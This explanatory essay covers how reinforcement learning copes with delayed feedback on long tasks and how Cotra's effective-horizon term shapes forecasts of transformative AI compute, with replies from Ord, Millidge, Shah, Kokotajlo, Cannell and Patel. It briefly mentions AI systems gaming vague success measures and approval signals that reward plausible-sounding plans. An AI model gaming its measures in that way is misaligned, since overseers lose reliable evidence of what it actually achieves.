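# Techniques that shorten the feedback horizon of long tasks, and what they mean for AI forecasts

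## Long tasks, delayed feedback and the cost of training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and gets a score, and training makes the actions that came before good scores more likely. It works best when the score comes soon. When a task takes hours or months and the only score comes at the end, each attempt takes a lot of time and computation but reveals little about which of its many actions were good. Techniques for getting useful feedback sooner include learned estimates of how an attempt is going, rewards for intermediate steps, and imitation of human examples. How well these work also matters for forecasting. One well-known method estimates when AI will transform the economy from the computation needed to train such an AI, and that computation estimate can shift by a factor of ten million depending on how long a model must act before it gets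 useful feedback.

### The elements of reinforcement learning

The learner is an *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*, such as a chessboard, a simulated robot or a computer with a web browser. At each step the agent observes something and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's *parameters*, the many adjustable values its behaviour depends on. After an action the environment may return a *reward*, a single number. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the last. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task.

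The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field gives two reasons for discounting. Cash now is better than cash later, and a discounted sum usually stays finite even if the episode never ends. Practice is looser than the formula suggests, since many systems aim at the undiscounted return and use the discount only inside their estimates.

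Those estimates come from a *value function*, which gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its policy. Reward and value can differ widely. For a chess player who is a rook ahead in a quiet position, the reward is zero, but the value is close to that of a win.

*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines an action's credit as the difference in final reward between taking that action and taking a substitute, averaged over many repetitions. Both runs must start from exactly the same situation and follow the same rules afterwards. Many environments can't be returned to an earlier state; a sent email, for example, can't be unsent. Without that ability, the problem can be worse than noisy data. Zhang constructs a case in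 which even a full record of the visible text, the action and the outcome is not enough to tell whether the action helped or hurt.

### One reward after a thousand actions

A final score is a weak guide to the value of any single action. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step of a 1,000-step task. One button adds a point to the final score and the other adds nothing. The agent doesn't yet know which is which, so it presses at random. Final scores average 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Pressing the right button at step 340, rather than the other, raises the expected score by one point. An agent that sees only final scores therefore has to detect a one-point effect among about 16 points of noise from the other 999 presses.

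The agent needs about 4,000 episodes, or four million presses, for the difference between the two buttons to reach two standard errors. The same episodes provide data on all 1,000 decisions at once, though about one decision in forty will still be wrong. If the agent saw the point from each press immediately, it would need only two episodes to find the right button at every step. The number of episodes grows in proportion to the length of the task, so a ten-step version needs only about 40. The agent needs even more episodes if it learns only whether its total passed 500, rather than the score itself. The right button at one step then changes the chance of passing by about 2.5 percentage points, and the agent needs roughly 6,300 episodes. Real agents can do better than this because they apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones and improve as they go, but they face the same kind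 of noise.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment. An agent saw a random handwritten digit at each step and had to name it. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon, the number of steps of later reward that the training algorithm counted towards each guess. Those later rewards didn't depend on the guess, so counting them only added noise. The number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy came close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The fixed amount is the training needed to learn the task with immediate feedback, and the rest is the extra training needed because of the noise. In the button task the fixed amount is almost nothing. Lengthening a short horizon therefore adds little to the total, which grows in proportion to the horizon only once the horizon is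 long. Hilton and colleagues doubt whether realistic tasks ever reach that stage. Their experiment also leaves out a difficulty of real long tasks, where an agent may have to search for a long time before it finds any success to learn from.

Language models now train on episodes far longer than 1,000 actions, if each *token* (a word or piece of a word) counts as one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Agents that browse the web or repair software take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and Zhang puts their totals at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. The simplest training methods give every token in an episode the same credit, so if a wrong move at turn 3 ruins the attempt, dozens of correct moves after it receive the same penalty. *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still describes turning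 one final outcome into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, and its own method raises success rates by at most 4.1 percentage points.

### From delay to computation

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the cost of delay into a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI (the TAI of the title), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The central formula is

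training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. F is the number of FLOP the model performs per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a human doing the same task would process in one second. The research group Epoch AI, in its guide to the forecast, repeats Cotra's illustration that people read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the processing of three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. P is the number of parameters. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and past experiments. At α = 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

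The remaining term, H, is the *effective horizon length*. Cotra defines it as the amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. In a passage that the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes at length, she explains that H can be long because true measures of success are rare and the substitutes noisy or biased, because an action's consequences take a long time to play out or depend heavily on chance, or because some important kinds of input almost never occur.

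In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra put the same question more simply by asking what counts as one data point. For a language model, it may be one word, with immediate feedback on the guess. In other cases it may be a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a college mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. At the longest, it is an animal's whole life, and the only feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

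Cotra's worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. It takes an hour or so of play to tell whether a change has made the model a better learner, so H is one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. Cotra picks a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, reasoning that much smaller models may be unable to learn complex new behaviour at all. The model has 3 × 10⁹ parameters and uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the steps are as follows.

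- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰, or 65 billion hours of play.
- Computation per data point: 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- Total: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

(The draft has 10¹¹ for P, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶, so the stated answer follows only from 3 × 10⁹.) If one second of play were enough to judge a change, the same model would cost about $65,000 to train. H multiplies everything else, so Cotra's median for a transformative model rises from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP as H goes from seconds to years. H is also the input Cotra was least sure of, and Epoch AI points out that nobody can calculate it directly or extrapolate it from past systems.

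The units have puzzled readers of the draft, because the definition describes an amount of data, Cotra states the result in seconds, and the formula requires seconds per data point. An amount of data can be stated in subjective seconds, which measure how long a human would need to take it in. These are seconds "per data point" because, by convention, one effective horizon's worth of experience counts as one data point, however many words or video frames it contains.

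### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers use "horizon" for at least four different lengths of time. Suppose an agent has to write a program that would take a skilled person ten hours.

*Task length* is the ten hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a "time horizon" of this kind, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR warns that the figure does not describe how long an AI can work by itself, and that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people. The estimates are also rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

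The *discount horizon* is the span over which the agent counts future rewards. The usual rule of thumb is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.999 gives 1,000 steps. Programmers choose the horizon and can set it to one hour even for a ten-hour task. In the interview with Filan, Cotra put the horizon at 7 seconds for the Atari-playing systems of 2015 and at 5 to 10 minutes for the agents that played Dota 2 and StarCraft around 2020.

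The *feedback horizon* is the time between an action and the signal used to evaluate it in training. If automatic tests score the program every ten minutes during a ten-hour programming task, the feedback horizon is at most ten minutes.

*Effective horizon length* is Cotra's H, and it need not match any of the others. It could be well under ten minutes if the model mostly has to learn to write correct lines of code and can learn each one from nearby text. It could exceed ten hours if the tests are so unreliable that one finished program gives little evidence of whether the model has improved. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the discount sets only an upper bound on the horizon that matters for learning, and that this horizon may lengthen during training as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

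Cotra's written definition of H includes noise and sparse feedback, but in the interview Cotra separated noise from delay. If a trainer reveals the right answer for only one image in ten, the model needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. If a reward comes only after the agent has walked to the kitchen, put on the coffee, waited for it to boil and poured it, parallel work can't shorten the wait, and only rewards along the way can help. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but couldn't make a similar assumption about delay because horizons were already growing.

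### Four kinds of cost

A technique that gives feedback sooner may save experience in the real environment, computation, human labels (judgements and demonstrations) or calendar time. Saving one often requires more of another, and a large saving can make that increase easy to miss.

Reinforcement learning research mostly reports how many steps or episodes of experience training needs. Hilton and colleagues note that this counts the cost of running the environment but ignores the cost of running the model. They add the two, so the total is proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where E is the number of interactions, N is the size of the model, and Nₑ is the size of a model that would cost as much to run as the environment. When the environment is expensive, it is cheaper overall to use a bigger model that learns from fewer interactions. However, a bigger model can reduce the number of interactions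 only so far. On the video game StarPilot, their fitted curves imply that even an infinitely large network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same score.

Human labels trade off against computation in a similar way. A person can reward an agent's individual steps, which gives quick feedback but takes a lot of the person's time. Cotra describes an approach that needs less human time, in which a small model is trained to predict a modest number of human judgements and then used a vast number of times to train the large one. At the opposite extreme, a person gives one verdict on a finished piece of work, such as a novel that took the model a few subjective years to write. This needs very few labels but far more computation. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a model would use about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in one subjective year, or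 $3 million at the price above. A multi-year attempt would cost several times that for a single judgement.

The calendar time a training run takes depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Cotra told Filan that a run on 100 million data points often works best as 1,000 successive updates, each drawing on 100,000 data points processed in parallel. If each data point takes an hour of play at human speed, the 1,000 updates take about six weeks, but if each takes a year, they take 1,000 years. Cotra's answer is to run the model thousands of times faster than a person and to involve people in only a tiny share of its experience. That can work for a simulated world or a mathematical proof, but a field trial of a new crop still takes a season.

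The formula for training FLOP covers only one of these four costs. A robot that learns to grasp in a day instead of a month because it rehearses in simulation may well use more computation. If so, the technique saves robot time but raises the figure that goes into the forecast.

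## The case that training cost grows with the length of the task

The case for a long H starts from what transformative work demands. Cotra asked what a model trained in 2020 would have to do to raise economic growth tenfold, which would double the economy by about 2024. It could take over so many jobs that large parts of the economy ran at machine speed, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering to bring forward another transformative technology. Either way, it would often face subjects that its training data barely covered. A model replacing an arbitrary employee would have to learn the job after starting it, and one automating science would have to absorb new ideas with little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up.

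### Why a better learner may take months to recognise

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is slow at this kind of learning. After each batch of examples, it moves the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It applies the same rule to every example, whereas a person who gets a surprising result can reason about what it implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon hand-design a learning rule that needed as few examples as people do.

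Her best guess was that transformative AI would need *meta-learning*, in which gradient descent slowly trains a model, over a vast number of examples, to learn new skills quickly. The model learns these skills by an internal procedure that may be far more sophisticated than gradient descent. Each test has to present something new and leave time to learn it, so that training favours models that learn well over models that merely know a lot. An hour was enough for the video-game learner, but learning a research field may take months.

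Cotra had no measurement of how long such tests must last, so she used evolution as a rough guide. Dogs learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and circus animals learn long routines that their ancestors never needed. She inferred that natural selection tuned the brain's architecture, motivations and childhood development for efficient learning over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. If selecting a slightly better learner over a slightly worse one took about that long, the effective horizon for training an efficient learner may be about as long.

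In this argument, only the length of a generation comes from evolution, and the number of data points comes from how neural networks scale. Cotra separately considers the hypothesis that training must repeat all the computation in evolutionary history, which she estimates at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Inferring the horizon from the length of a generation is the weakest step in the argument. Natural selection tested an animal only through its survival and offspring, and chance affected both. Cotra herself expects that engineers could build cleaner tests of the abilities they want. The length of a generation is therefore evidence of how long evolution's test took, but a shorter test may exist. She calls the long horizon a "naive" default and says the true figure could be much lower.

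### Three ranges and their costs

Cotra split the possible values of H into three ranges and estimated the training compute for each. Within a range, she treated every tenfold step as equally likely.

| Range | Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training cost | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | ~10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | ~3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
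| Long | about 9 hours to 32 years | 1 year | ~10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The remaining 35% covers three other biological comparisons and the chance that none of them is high enough. (The lower limit of the long range looks like a slip in the draft. Cotra says that the ranges are equally wide, and a median of one year then implies a lower limit of 1.7 weeks.)

Even the short range was unaffordable in 2020. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's output that year. In the forecast, cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets close the gap, so a larger H makes the predicted date later.

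These estimates of training compute differ by more than the change in H alone would produce. From one range to the next, the median horizon grows a thousandfold, while the median compute grows by a factor of about 3,000. With Cotra's central values for a transformative model, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the training formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP at a horizon of 32 seconds and 2 × 10³⁸ at one year. That is a millionfold increase, while her stated medians increase by a factor of ten million.

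### How one percent of the data can set the price

A model wouldn't spend all its training on year-long tasks, because most of what it has to learn, such as grammar or how to use a keyboard, can be learned from quick feedback. Even so, simple arithmetic still supports the view that training cost grows with the length of the task.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 data points last one subjective second and the other lasts a year. The average length is then about 315,000 seconds, or 3.7 days, and the year-long data points use more than 99.999% of the computation. If 10% of the data points last a year, the average is 36 days. The longest data points also use most of the computation if the data is spread evenly over ten lengths, each ten times the previous one, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years). The average is then three and a half years, and the longest tenth of the data uses 90% of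 the computation.

Training cost stays low only if the share of long data falls almost as fast as its length grows. Cotra tried a model in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 4.4 years when *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes when *q* is 0.8. In the second case, only about one data point in two million lasts a billion seconds (32 years), but these still account for more than half of the total training cost.

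The dispute is over how few long examples a model needs once it has learned everything it can from short ones. Cotra considered using the human genome as a guide, since its 750 megabytes might limit how much evolution had to learn over whole lifetimes. That version gives a median estimate of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP for training. She gave it a weight of only 10%, partly because it implied that a few million dollars should already have been enough to train a model that could learn new video games as people do, and in 2020 nobody had one. When Cotra began the project, she was most drawn to the view that long examples dominate training compute. By the end she was very uncertain, and she thought that differing intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over timelines.

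### Tasks that nobody can practise a billion times

A later version of Cotra's argument concerns how much experience is available for training, rather than how much it costs. The AI Futures Project points out that companies train models mostly on tasks that are quick to run and easy to grade, and that an AI in a data centre can't start a company, lead a political campaign or fight a war a billion times a day. Even a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play.

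The games are the easier problem because copies of a model can play them in parallel. At Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten billion hours of play takes about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well below any of her three medians. A company, though, needs customers, staff and investors who respond at their own speed, and more computation doesn't provide more of them. Cotra's sketch of long-horizon training avoids this limit by having populations of agents compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The difficulty is then to make the simulation realistic enough that what the agents learn also applies to real customers and voters.

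The same AI Futures Project essay still gives 2027 as the most likely year for AI that matches or beats the best human programmers, because companies were adding longer tasks to training and improving data efficiency. But code is unusually easy to test, so we can't infer much from this forecast about when AI will match founders or campaign managers.

Dwarkesh Patel applied this worry to office work in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. An agent that does someone's taxes may have to work through emails, receipts and websites for two hours before anyone can check the result. Patel added that there was no pretraining dataset of people using computers comparable in size to the text of the internet. A model would therefore start out knowing less about the task and get feedback later.

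### At most one bit per attempt

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantified the shortage of feedback in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the university's AI Governance Initiative. In *pretraining*, a language model predicts each token of existing text and then sees the right answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from one prediction. Late in training, when the model can already guess most of the text, the figure is nearer 3 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was.

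Ord guesses that OpenAI's model o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take people an hour and a half and that it completed half the time. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens, roughly a millionth of what pretraining offers for the same computation. For month-long projects, Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month is a slow way to make progress.

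One bit is also the best case. In an essay on bits per sample for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel works out how the figure depends on the chance of success, *p*:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of one bit of information when the probability of success, *p*, is 50%. At 1% it gives 0.08 bits, and at one in 100,000 it gives about 0.0002, because failure is almost certain. Seeing the correct answer, as in pretraining, gives −log₂ *p* bits, or about 17 bits when *p* is one in 100,000.

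Training on long tasks is less efficient because each attempt takes more compute and success is rarer. Take an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and fails if it makes any mistake. It completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and learns up to 0.93 bits per attempt. It completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts and learns up to 0.0004 bits per attempt. The task is ten times longer, but each bit takes about 20,000 times as many steps. Trainers can greatly reduce this inefficiency by choosing tasks that the model completes about half the time, if such tasks exist and teach the right skills.

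Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may not absorb all the information available. He also notes that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, for example, is worth much less than knowing whether a program works.

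Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, bases a reply on that last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. Millidge argues that this is possible because most of the information in pretraining concerns words that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while every bit from a verdict concerns success. He points out that if the number of bits determined how well training works, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token should work far better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well.

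Millidge accepts the rest of the argument. A few bits of well-targeted information are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and they could never teach it language from scratch. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has a capacity of about 3 × 10¹³ bits and was trained on 10¹³ tokens of text. At one bit per million tokens, filling that capacity would take 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens, three million times the amount in its training text. The one-bit argument thus gives an estimate of the tokens needed per bit, but not of how many bits a long task requires. It is strongest for skills that are missing from the pretraining data and whose value becomes clear only at the end of the task.

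### The early signal that would break the argument

All these versions assume that nothing available early in a task reliably shows whether the model is improving at the skills that matter. Cotra says explicitly that the long-horizon estimate holds only if there is no "shortcut" through human feedback, breaking tasks into parts or similar methods. She thought such shortcuts plausible enough to give the long range half the probability of the medium one. She reasoned that they might well shorten a naive horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. Cutting it to seconds or minutes would take a factor of 100,000 or more. She still considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

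Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes signals of the kind the argument rules out, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. The first is nearly the same as Cotra's own example with a horizon of one hour. If an hour of play reliably picked out the models that would also learn a profession faster over a year, the horizon for training such learners would fall by a factor of almost 9,000, and the cost would fall with it. A defender of the argument has to say that the hour-long test misses something, such as the ability to build up knowledge over months, or that it stops being informative once models are trained to do well on it. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, makes the second objection, arguing that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals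 into measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that real improvements in learning algorithms show up on many different measures at once, as the transformer architecture did when it spread from translation to other tasks.

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has quick tests of success. He still thinks GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI to improve first at research that it can check quickly, and then to use that research to produce systems that learn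 everything else.

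## The case that long tasks can be trained with short feedback

People who think short feedback can train an AI for long tasks disagree about why. Cotra thought engineers might shorten the horizon with a range of techniques, most of which still needed a lot of work. Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the possibility that a model could learn almost everything by predicting human data and then need only a little practice on long tasks. Jacob Cannell would drop the horizon from the calculation.

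### Cotra's list of shortcuts

Cotra gives six reasons why the horizon might be much shorter than the length of an animal generation. One is that people can supply the early signal themselves, either by showing a model how experts behave or by rewarding actions they expect to have good results later. She compares this to raising small children, who mostly want immediate approval and get it for brushing their teeth and doing their homework. Children can learn to brush without first getting a cavity because their parents rely on what dentists learned from people who didn't brush. Human feedback passes on what people already know about long-run results, so it helps least where nobody knows those results yet, such as at the frontier of a science.

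A model could also learn to reason in short steps and then chain many of them together. People who sell a company can usually explain the decision this way. For example, the offer is good because the company would need many more users to be worth more, and the owner doesn't know how to find them. Engineers could train a model to make such small judgements, let it chain thousands of them together to reach a decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. The Go program AlphaGo Zero worked roughly like this. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, and its network was then trained to favour the moves the search had selected. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from the result of every finished game, and it could search reliably because Go has exact rules. A chain of judgements about a company has neither advantage, and one early mistake can invalidate every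 later step.

Some skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones without further training. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing size would eventually solve much longer sums, because the simplest way to do well on all of them is to learn the rules of arithmetic. She adds that people can work towards results more than a generation away, even though natural selection could not have trained them on tasks that long.

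Other long-range behaviour may be so simple that a few examples are enough to learn it. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that earns a point only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move is hard but gives quick feedback, while the rule "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but very little of the network's capacity to store. If only one data point in a million has to be that long and the rest take one step, the average is barely above one step. She thinks something similar happened when OpenAI's agent beat people at the team battle game Dota 2, since its fast combat was superb and its whole-game strategy only middling. She doesn't know how typical such cases are, because nobody can easily measure how much of a network's capacity goes to each skill.

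The last two items concern the work itself. Much valuable work comes in short episodes, such as a doctor seeing a new patient or a venture capitalist deciding whether to back a company. And where the result takes years to appear, the agent may need to act only at the start. The venture capitalist's work fits both descriptions, because the decision takes a few days and the company then succeeds or fails without much further help. Cotra expects simulating the world to take much less computation than running the agent, so continuing the simulation after the agent has acted would add little. In the real world, waiting for the result takes almost no computation, but the trainer still has to wait years.

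These methods can work together. For jobs that last hours or days, engineers might find that most of what a model learns in five-minute tasks carries over, and use a few day-long examples to teach the simple habits it still lacks. Human feedback and chains of short reasoning steps could then help with the harder skills, and people could do whatever the model still can't. Cotra expected this to take a lot of infrastructure and know-how that didn't exist in 2020.

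### Learning almost everything by prediction

Cotra had also heard a more optimistic view, in which almost all the learning happens through prediction, with feedback after every word. To predict well, a model has to learn concepts it can reuse in many jobs, and on this view it then needs very little extra training to reach human level in those jobs. Her own sketch of an automated call centre uses the same approach on a small scale. The model first learns English from the internet, then imitates transcripts of real calls, and finally practises against customers' ratings. The ratings come after a few minutes, but her best guess is that the horizon is much shorter than a call, because learning to produce sensible English is probably a significant part of the training and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

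Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, and Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, debated the idea in 2021. Kokotajlo pointed out that training can include many long tasks and still have a short average horizon. Shah then recalled making much the same argument to Cotra. He had said that developers could use most of the computation for pretraining, then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the long task with negligible additional computation.

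Neither Shah nor Kokotajlo was sure that this would be enough. Shah put 30% of the weight on short horizons, 40% on medium ones and 10% on long ones, while Kokotajlo put 50%, 20% and 10%. Each also ran his own version of Cotra's forecast with all the weight on short horizons. Shah's median date became 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo's became 2031. The remaining ten-year gap between them came from the other numbers they had changed, so those mattered about as much as the horizon.

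Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from text alone. As he remembered it, GPT-3 got about half the answers right on a large set of exam questions on which other AI systems did no better than chance. Shah replied that a Google search would probably beat GPT-3 on the same questions, and that he didn't care much about comparisons of memory.

The pretraining view can allow for a lot of practice on long tasks. With Cotra's central values for a transformative model, pretraining takes about 650 trillion data points. If each lasts one subjective second, a million practice attempts of a subjective year each would add only about 5% to the computation. Practice would take as much computation as pretraining at about 20 million attempts, or one year-long data point for every 30 million short ones. That is still far below the 1% of data points that would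 make long tasks dominate. These figures assume that the attempts can take place on a computer.

Reinforcement learning, the practice that follows pretraining, is no longer a negligible part of the cost of training. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. The first increases were cheap because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of that cost, but further large increases won't be cheap.

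Shah and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether a horizon is a property of the training run or of the task. Kokotajlo took the first view, and suggested that people have a horizon of about a second because their brains update all the time. Shah thought this confused the learning method with the task. A good personal assistant is harder to build than a good summariser, even if both start from the same pretrained model, and Shah saw no other term in Cotra's formula that could account for the difference. He conceded that her written definition fitted Kokotajlo's reading, since she had assumed that developers would train each model for a single task. If H is close to one second for every model, as the pretraining view implies, the formula needs some other measure of how hard a task is.

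### Cannell's objection to the multiplier

Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, called the idea of horizon length ill-formed in comments on his own 2022 forecast. He argued that if long horizons increased the computation needed for training, researchers who study how performance grows with computation would have noticed and accounted for it.

Cannell considered two possible meanings of the term. If it refers to rare rewards, he replied, brains and advanced networks don't rely on them, because they learn from *self-supervised* signals, where the data contains the answers. An animal can guess what it is about to see and find out a moment later, thousands of times between meals. If the term refers to the resources that meta-learning requires, he said, developers can leave meta-learning out when it requires too many, and large networks may do it internally anyway.

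Cannell's own forecast assumes that ability depends on the total computation a system uses while learning. He estimated about 10²¹ operations for both a monkey's visual cortex and CLIP, an OpenAI image model that he ranked slightly above the monkey's cortex. He estimated 10²⁵ for a human brain, a million times less than Cotra's median for the short range. He concluded there was a 75% chance of human-level general AI by 2032.

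Cotra's formula doesn't produce that number even with H at one second. It still gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because it requires those 650 trillion data points, whereas a person of 32 has lived for only a billion seconds. Most of the gap between Cannell's estimate and Cotra's short range therefore comes from a disagreement over how much data a large network needs. Cotra had considered a similar comparison with a human lifetime and was quite sceptical of it. Shah expected networks to need more data than people do because evolution built useful knowledge into the brain that designers would find hard to copy.

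Cannell didn't consult Cotra's report while writing his forecast, and he left readers to test her formula against past systems. Some of his comparisons were also unreliable. He withdrew a claim that one AI played Minecraft as well as expert humans after an organiser of an AI Minecraft contest called it "wildly false". As for the missing research, Hilton and colleagues did find the effect in their digit experiment.

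Cannell's answer on meta-learning is the least convincing part of his argument. Cotra treated meta-learning as essential, and a model can get feedback every second on what it sees but none on whether its way of learning a profession is good. Dwarkesh Patel's remark that GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job suggests that dense prediction hasn't yet taught models to learn a profession well. But Cannell is right that a rare reward doesn't have to determine how much training a model needs when the same experience offers so much else to learn from.

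### Different bets on know-how

Cotra expected engineers to spend years working out how to give good early feedback. Shah's version needs much less of this work, because the model gets most of its ability from data that already exists. Cannell thought that a lack of new algorithms rarely held AI back, and that hardware was harder to come by than ideas.

Know-how has made a large difference. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later estimates. It puts the yearly gain in training efficiency at 200%, while she assumed 30%. Over six years, a 200% yearly gain would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 700, and a 30% gain by a factor of about 5. But the 200% figure covers every kind of improvement, so it doesn't show how much came from earlier feedback.

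The three positions also suggest different patterns of progress. If engineers have to build good signals for each field, AI should advance fastest where results are easy to check. If most of AI's ability comes from prediction, it should do best in fields where people have left the most records. If only total computation matters, the length of a task and the ease of checking it should make little difference.

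*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would complete half of such software engineering tasks, even when they would take a person years or decades. The forecast covers only fairly difficult tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The emphasis on checking fits Cotra's position well and is awkward for anyone who thinks feedback hardly matters. It doesn't count against the pretraining view, because programmers have also left enormous records of their work.

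### What the disagreement turns on

A longer task takes more compute per attempt, but it is less clear whether it also needs more attempts. If a task ten times as long needs ten times as many attempts, training on it takes a hundred times as much compute. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an Epoch AI researcher found some support in reinforcement learning theory for the idea that longer tasks need more attempts, and thought it might hold when a model trains directly on the task. A model may need far fewer long attempts if it practices on easier tasks first or brings over skills from other training.

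Any early signal also has to predict the final result. A supervisor who approves each step in a business plan may be favoring plans that sound good rather than plans that work, and more approvals of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to follow at least some plans to the end and compare the results with the early scores. That may take hundreds of long attempts rather than millions, but it may have to be done repeatedly in a field where conditions keep changing.

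The views also differ on where early signals come from. Cotra's methods rely heavily on people to judge, demonstrate or design tests. Pretraining uses records that people have already made, which are plentiful for programming but scarce for tasks such as running a hospital. Cannell's self-supervised signals come from experience and never run out, but they reward a model for predicting what will happen, which it can do well without knowing how to respond.

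It is also unclear how well short training carries over to long tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* puts the feedback loop for running a company at up to 100 million times as long as the one for balancing a pole on one's hand. People learning to run a company probably still get much of their feedback in far less than months, but nobody knows how to divide the job into its shorter parts or how much each part matters. The paper therefore doubts that forecasters can calculate a useful horizon for transformative AI, but still leans towards shorter horizons.

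One argument for training with short feedback is that long projects mostly repeat a few skills, such as making a plan, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. A model could practise these on tasks that take an afternoon and then use them on a project that takes a year. But a model that can do every part of a project may still not know which parts the project needs. The software results don't settle this, because the program's tests give the model feedback while it works. Better evidence would come from a year-long project in which the model gets no reliable sign of success until the end.

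## Whether the number of attempts must grow with task length

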